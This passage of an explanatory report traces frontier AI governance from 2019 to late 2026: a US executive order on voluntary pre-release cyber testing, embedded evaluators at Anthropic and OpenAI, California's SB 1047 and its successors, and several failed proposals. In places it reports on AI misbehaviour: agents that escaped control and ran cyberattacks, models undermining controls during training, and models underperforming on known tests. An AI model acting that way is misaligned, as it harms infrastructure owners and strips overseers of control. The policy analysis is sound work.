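1. The agencies build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
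2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

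A developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October could therefore give the government access on 1 September. The order sets no date for general release, although The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* described the 30 days as a period before public release.

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This wording is narrower than a ban on licensing because it does not affect any power the government holds under other laws.

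The order does not specify what happens if the tests find something alarming. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that officials and developers might still disagree about a flaw or how to fix it when the 30 days ended. The developer could then apparently go ahead with the release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added that the scheme would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part or if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly.

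### Mythos and the withdrawn draft

The administration disliked regulation, but Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade it to act. Mythos can find and attack unknown software flaws without human direction. The ability that helps banks and hospitals repair their systems could also let criminals shut those systems down, so Anthropic at first gave the model to only a handful of partners through Project Glasswing.

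Senior officials had approved an earlier version of the order, with input from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, had told him the industry feared the order would harm innovation and its ability to compete with China. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration had reportedly also considered compulsory reviews but dropped the idea.

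In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the final order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final order cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order also had agencies consult NIST through the commerce secretary instead of directly. The Brennan Center noted that Sacks dropped his opposition once the window was shorter. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managining director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump then signed practically the same document.

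### Which parts came from where

Government testing before release was already an established idea, because the American and British institutes had access to companies' unreleased models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as a continuation of companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, redirected towards cybersecurity. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the testing but complained that Trump had revoked a Biden order containing the same idea.

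The definition of a covered model is the part of the order closest to AI governance researchers' work. Like the 2023 definition by Anderljung and colleagues, it depends on a model's capabilities, and the order contains no compute threshold. But it covers only hacking, and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which had been central to nonprofits' testing since ARC's work on GPT-4.

The order differs from the earlier proposals in two other ways. It sets a maximum testing period, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a minimum. It also lacks the second half of an if-then commitment. A model that passes the threshold goes to the government and then to selected partners, and the only safeguards required are those that protect the testing itself.

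The rest looks more like the work of security agencies. Classified benchmarks, a final decision by the NSA's director and the coordinated repair of software flaws are ordinary tools of national cyber defence. NIST, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. The idea of trusted partners probably came from the companies, since Anthropic had Project Glasswing and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak.

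The Record names three AI companies that helped shape the May draft, and no nonprofits. Agencies responsible for cyber defence would have wanted early access to Mythos even if no one had written papers about dangerous-capability evaluations. The researchers' main contribution was probably indirect, in that by 2026 companies were used to outside testing before release and the government had some experience of doing it.

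It is less clear whether the order put the right agencies in charge. The Brennan Center noted that the cybersecurity agency CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks. Levi and colleagues thought the British government had a more established role in testing through its AI Security Institute, although companies' cooperation there was also voluntary.

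### An unpublished framework

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary all remained open. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that companies would attend a meeting about it the next day, but would not say what it contained (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

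The administration had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the big companies had seen the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The Japanese technology site Cloud Watch had reported in August that the review did not cover models with downloadable weights. If so, it omits models that a developer cannot withdraw once people have copied them.

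There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who may take part or how the government picks trusted partners.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. To separate these roles, Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

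### Whether this is licensing

On 13 October, while the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. But the order imposes no penalty on a developer that stays out, limits the government to 30 days and expressly refuses to authorise licensing.

The evidence for Conner's description comes from the government's actions outside the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The classified tests did not yet exist, so the decision could not have depended on them.

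In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. CNBC attributed its main claim to two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

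Developers also had reasons to cooperate that the order does not mention. Levi and colleagues warned that companies outside the scheme might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. In February, the Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, but other companies could see how much a refusal might hurt them.

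The term "licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers but is misleading about the procedure. A licence applicant normally knows what it has to prove, receives a decision and can appeal against it. Here, a developer faces an unpublished threshold and an administration that has shown it can restrict a model by other means. Officials therefore have much of the power of a licensing authority, with fewer rules limiting how they use it.

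Some of the order's supporters wanted Congress to make the reviews compulsory. They included Senator Josh Hawley and two nonprofits, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. A statute would at least have to state who decides and on what grounds.

### METR moves into Anthropic

METR, an evaluator outside government, had long argued that testing a finished model just before release was too late. Evaluators would need much more access to the company to examine training and internal use.

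In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and wanted every frontier company to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

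Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR this access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators could see the secret material and tell the public what they concluded. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could require some redactions but could not veto METR's reports.

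Losing the veto was a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement, was written under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had less to reveal.

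METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first high-access study, came out on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Models that improve their successors could shorten the time available to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

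METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on an estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

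Deeper access made these conclusions better informed, but the public received less of the evidence behind them and cannot fully check them. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

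In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Karnofsky had admitted to feeling great pressure to conclude that models were below such thresholds. METR's ability to see internal data and disagree publicly is the strongest evidence so far that giving outside evaluators this access is worthwhile.

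### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a more limited version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire concentrate on training and internal use.

Apollo Research sent six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them or on their successors. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), works mainly with OpenAI's researchers as its audience. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like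 contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

| Arrangement | Scope | Right to publish | Redaction | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access; first study on the pace of AI research | Yes, with no company veto | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | At Anthropic's discretion, according to Gyges |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion during training, testing and internal use | Two reports | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | After four months, unless extended |
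| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Yes, under OpenAI's protocol | OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays | Covers specified assessments; more need a new agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Yes, except on models used only inside the company | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | After six weeks; a larger study is intended for 2027 |
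| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's protocol for all four assessors applies | No fixed term announced |

Beyond redaction, the restrictions bar Apollo from publishing what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

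Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. Its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. The unredacted report, which includes those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

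Transluce also stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting a different pledge, in which signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. The pilots may well satisfy that looser wording.

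### Guests or supervisors

The comparison with bank supervisors exaggerates the evaluators' power. A supervisor works for a regulator, and the bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

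METR contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that its review was independent. The concern that outside evaluators lack authority remains, because Anthropic could disregard the review.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a problem that a stronger contract would not solve. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims about it that are precise enough to verify. AI evaluators therefore have to exercise judgement, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against known rules. Other researchers need to see the evidence to improve on that judgement, so heavy redaction does more harm than it would in an ordinary audit.

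### California and the approved auditor

Evaluators could depend less on the companies that host them if a government decided who qualifies, as California's SB 813 proposed. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 with backing from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Under the original version, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models for three years at a time. Each body would have to explain how it would reduce risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. Later versions called these bodies independent verification organisations.

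The design resembles the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020, but their plan required every company to hire a licensed regulator that could impose fines. The original SB 813 made certification voluntary and rewarded certified developers with some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Clark and Hadfield worried that competing regulators would be lenient. Certifiers under SB 813 would have had even more reason to be lenient, because a company that disliked their terms could do without the certificate.

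AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addressed the problem that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. Its 2025 text called for a public registry of auditors enrolled with a state agency, and a way for people to report misconduct. Enrolment would help the state trace a bad auditor but would not by itself show that an auditor was competent.

After an executive order in September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued recommendations on 18 November that included mandatory outside oversight of frontier developers. Legislators had cut yearly audits from SB 53 14 months earlier, and Brundage and colleagues had included government-backed auditing among their options in 2020. If California adopts the recommendation, a developer in the state could no longer end outside scrutiny by declining to renew an agreement.

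## 2019 to 2026: proposals that were not adopted

California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended an emergency shutdown power in November 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to keep the ability to switch off their most powerful models. Researchers, campaigners and company executives made several other prominent proposals between 2019 and 2026 that no government or company fully adopted. These proposals help test explanations of why others succeeded. For instance, if a rule seems to have passed because it was cheap, that explanation is weaker if cheaper rules failed.

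### A promise to share enormous profits

In January 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI published *The Windfall Clause*. They wanted AI companies to sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became a noticeable share of the world economy. One illustrative schedule took nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe

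1% × $0.9 trillion + 20% × $1 trillion = $209 billion.

A company that made less than $100 billion would owe nothing, so the promise would have cost AI developers almost nothing in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American corporate law would allow directors to sign the promise, and that signing would win goodwill from employees, governments and the public.

No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with any excess going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns, and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company, so the nonprofit would still share in very large profits.

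The clause would have cost companies little while such profits seemed remote. But once investors were buying shares in the hope of those profits, a promise to give much of the money away would have made the shares less attractive. Anthropic's commitment to pause similarly became harder to keep as the dangerous capabilities came closer.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits.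 More than 30,000 people signed it.

The pause was supposed to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify it. Two days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the organisers suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above a compute threshold, and conceded that the necessary reforms would take longer than six months. They thought that the labs might welcome a pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve this pressure.

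No lab paused in response to the letter. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected a pause, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI in July 2023.

The organisers' less prominent requests did better. They had asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and seven months later Biden's executive order required owners of large clusters to report them. However, in 2021 Whittlestone and Clark had already suggested monitoring compute, so the letter may have added more urgency than new ideas. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), the institute's Anthony Aguirre welcomed the order, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act, but wrote that companies had, if anything, sped up.

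The idea returned in a weaker form in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Musk agreed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted leading labs to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. He did not propose a fixed halt. Unlike his pledge to admit outside evaluators, a limit on speed would depend on other companies and governments.

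Competition still stood in the way of a slowdown. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". In October, OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would soon publish concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier".

### A licence to build frontier models

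In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In July, Anderljung and colleagues included licensing among their options for governments. In September, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short framework for a law.

Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A licensed company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control data quality and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and people harmed by AI could sue them.

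A licensing requirement is much stronger than a duty to publish a safety framework, because the company must get and keep the regulator's permission. It also raises the cost of entering the market, and critics feared that established companies would use it to keep out smaller competitors and developers of freely available models. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside Altman, preferred rules for particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency.

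The framework did not become law, and Altman, its best-known supporter in the industry, changed position. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. In November 2026, Newsom complained that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight of AI. By then, the Trump administration had used export controls and informal pressure to gain some of the power of a licensing authority without such a law.

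### An international inspectorate or laboratory

Six days after Altman's testimony, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or computing power and restrict their deployment. In June 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of the idea but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency.

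Lewis Ho and colleagues compared several designs that July in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One was a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, where countries share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. The laboratory would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Ho and colleagues cautioned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, and that the companies might not want to share their models.

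Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and have relatively few uses. AI chips have many ordinary uses, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. An AI inspector would therefore have to examine how a country used its chips, including those in secret military facilities. The United States and China would both have to accept such inspections for an international agency to cover most frontier development.

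Governments have so far created bodies without such powers. In 2024, a UN advisory group declined to recommend an AI agency for the time being. In 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can carry out inspections. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited CERN in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for large AI data centres, but the centres were mainly meant to give European researchers and companies more computing power.

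Amodei revived part of the idea in 2026. He thought rival governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected it to be harder for them to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for models that improve themselves.

### Controls built into chips

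Location checks could help an inspectorate, or an exporting country, find out where chips had gone. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a broader plan in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024. A secure component on each chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign statements about the chip or its use, and could also limit what the chip did without a valid licence.

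To check a location, a server at a known site sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip that answered a Singapore server this quickly could not be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves little, because an ordinary network delay could explain it. The method also fails if a smuggler extracts the secret key and answers from somewhere else.

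Location checks show where a chip is but not what it is computing. Usage controls, such as a limit on how many chips can work together without a licence, could be more informative. But they would be harder to secure, because the owner has the hardware and a strong reason to tamper with it.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. Later that month, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia responded publicly that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them.

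Nvidia's November 2026 tracking requirement for specialist cloud companies abroad is a partial adoption, limited to the location check. No government is known to require chips that block unlicensed work.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California came closer than Congress to enacting strict rules. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three nonprofit sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill combined a compute threshold, if-then commitments, outside audits, incident reports and checks on cloud customers. Researchers had mostly proposed these measures separately.

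The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing to train. It also covered some expensive modified versions. A developer would have had to:

- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down promptly all the copies it controlled
- write a safety protocol before training, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general access to the full one
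- test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage
- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours

Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut off their access. A state Board of Frontier Models would have updated the definition of a covered model and issued guidance. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

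The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A developer that spent $100 million on that computing could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation.

### The campaign and the veto

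OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and California's chamber of commerce opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI. Eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened, which Pho called an unusual move on a state bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that the bill would harm universities and developers of open models.

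Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic at first asked for changes. In August 2024, legislators amended the bill to remove a proposed new agency and to prevent the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

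According to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

In his message vetoing California's SB 1047, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone.

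The objection to the threshold, though serious, does not explain the veto well. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, excludes small developers from its main duties, and applies regardless of how a customer uses the model. The larger difference between the two bills is that SB 53 neither forbids the release of a dangerous model nor lets the state hold a developer liable for failing to prevent harm.

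Senator Scott Wiener responded to the veto by saying that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that Congress was too paralysed to fill the gap. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and predicted that the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California to show how seriously he took regulating the industry. The bill's sponsors cited the same figure to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world.

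### The parts that came back

| SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Kept as a published framework | In force |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, with a narrower definition and usually 15 days | In force; governor recommends expanding it |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept, without contractors | In force |
| CalCompute | Kept | State law provides for planning it |
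| Yearly outside audit | Dropped | Governor recommends mandatory independent testing |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Governor recommends it, with a state power to order a shutdown |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Dropped | Governor recommends state safety standards |
| Checks on cloud customers | Dropped | Not among the governor's main proposals |

Governor Newsom changed his position after AI agents escaped and carried out cyberattacks that summer. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributed the change to growing public alarm. On 18 September, Newsom asked officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent body regularly checking that it worked (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

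The resulting recommendation would give the state more direct power than SB 1047 would have. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the attorney general would have had to go to court to force a shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on the new proposals after taking office in January 2027, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported. According to Moses, California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and taking effect sooner usually requires a two-thirds vote.

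A legal power to order a shutdown may also be hard to use. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. Officials might not know where the system was running, and data centres have backup power. Colgan and colleagues complained that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. A tested shutdown switch inside an AI company would help with models on the company's own computers, but it could not reach a stolen copy.

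### Four explanations for failure

The table compares conditions when each proposal was made, or when it had its best chance.

| Proposal | Cost to companies | Did a company already do it? | Could an official act alone? | Had an event created demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Almost none at first | OpenAI, in part | No official needed | No |
| Six-month pause | Very high | No | Probably not | Yes, GPT-4 |
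| Federal licensing | High, especially for newcomers | No | No | Yes, ChatGPT |
| International agency | Uncertain | No | No | Yes, ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Chip location checks | Low to build, but a risk to foreign sales | Not as a general requirement until 2026 | Probably, through export rules | Yes, chip smuggling |
| SB 1047 | Moderate to high | Safety frameworks, but not the full set of duties | No | Not until 2026 |

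The burden on companies is a good explanation for why labs did not pause, since a lab that stopped alone would have given its competitors six months to gain ground. It does not explain why companies ignored the windfall clause when adopting it would have cost them almost nothing. A heavy burden also does not always prevent adoption, since the EU imposed testing and risk-management duties on developers despite their complaints.

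Karnofsky's view is that governments can most easily require what companies already do. The outcome of SB 1047 fits this view. SB 53 kept the bill's requirement that developers have a safety framework, but not its yearly audits or its ban on releasing dangerous models. Illinois is a counterexample, because in 2026 it made yearly audits compulsory although they were still not standard practice.

One explanation is that these proposals needed approval from legislators or other governments. Licensing needed Congress and an international agency needed a treaty, while Biden could order developers to report large training runs, and ministers could open testing institutes, without new legislation. SB 1047 and the cloud identity rule don't fit this explanation. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Two presidents ordered the cloud identity rule without Congress, and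 the Commerce Department still did not finish it.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 created much demand for action in 2023 but did not lead to a pause or a licensing law. Politicians could respond with easier measures that were already available, such as voluntary commitments and reporting duties. Events are a better guide to when a rejected idea will return than to whether it will be adopted. Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch within weeks of learning about the escapes, although the arguments for it had changed little since 2024.

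None of the four explanations fits chip location checks well. The checks were fairly cheap to build, smuggling had created demand for them, and the Commerce Department could probably have made them a condition of export. The delay more likely came from Nvidia's resistance and the government's wish to keep foreign customers buying American chips. The explanations also fit the windfall clause poorly. Its low cost and OpenAI's partial precedent should have helped it, and companies could sign without anyone's permission. Its main difficulty may have been that the benefits would go to the world in general, at some uncertain date, so no particular group had much reason to campaign for it.

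## Joint authorship, shared funding and job moves

Cullen O'Keefe was at GovAI when he and his colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. By July 2023 he worked at OpenAI and was one of the main writers of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which set out how governments could regulate the most capable models. Its first author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, but a third of the authors had posts at AI companies, so the paper was not simply a think tank's proposal that companies and governments later took up. GovAI also got most of its money from a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic.

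### Who wrote the two papers of 2023

The table counts authors by affiliation for *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Shevlane and colleagues published two months earlier. Anyone with a company post counts under the company, so Gillian Hadfield appears under OpenAI.

| Employer | *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, May 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 |
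|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft and Cohere's research lab | 0 | 2 |
| GovAI | 2 | 4 |
| Other universities, think tanks and nonprofits | 6 | 10 |
| A law firm, Akin | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 24 |

These numbers understate OpenAI's part in the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues credited three people with significant contributions that included writing and research: Anderljung, Jade Leung and O'Keefe. Leung and O'Keefe were at OpenAI. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit, is listed under Harvard but did the work as an OpenAI contractor. Some of the other authors may only have commented on a draft or attended a workshop about it, and according to a note in the paper, authors did not necessarily agree with every claim.

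The acknowledgements also list Jack Clark of Anthropic, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, Holden Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance.

Thirteen of the 21 people who wrote the May paper were company staff. Paul Christiano of ARC, whose team had tested GPT-4, was also a co-author, and seven of the 21 went on to co-write the July paper. Both papers recommended outside scrutiny of models before release. An official who read both might have mistaken this for agreement between two separate groups.

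### What became of the recommendations

Anderljung and colleagues proposed ways for governments to set, monitor and enforce safety standards, along with a first list of what the standards should contain. By December 2026, most of their recommendations had some equivalent in company policy or law.

| Recommendation, July 2023 | Nearest equivalent by December 2026 |
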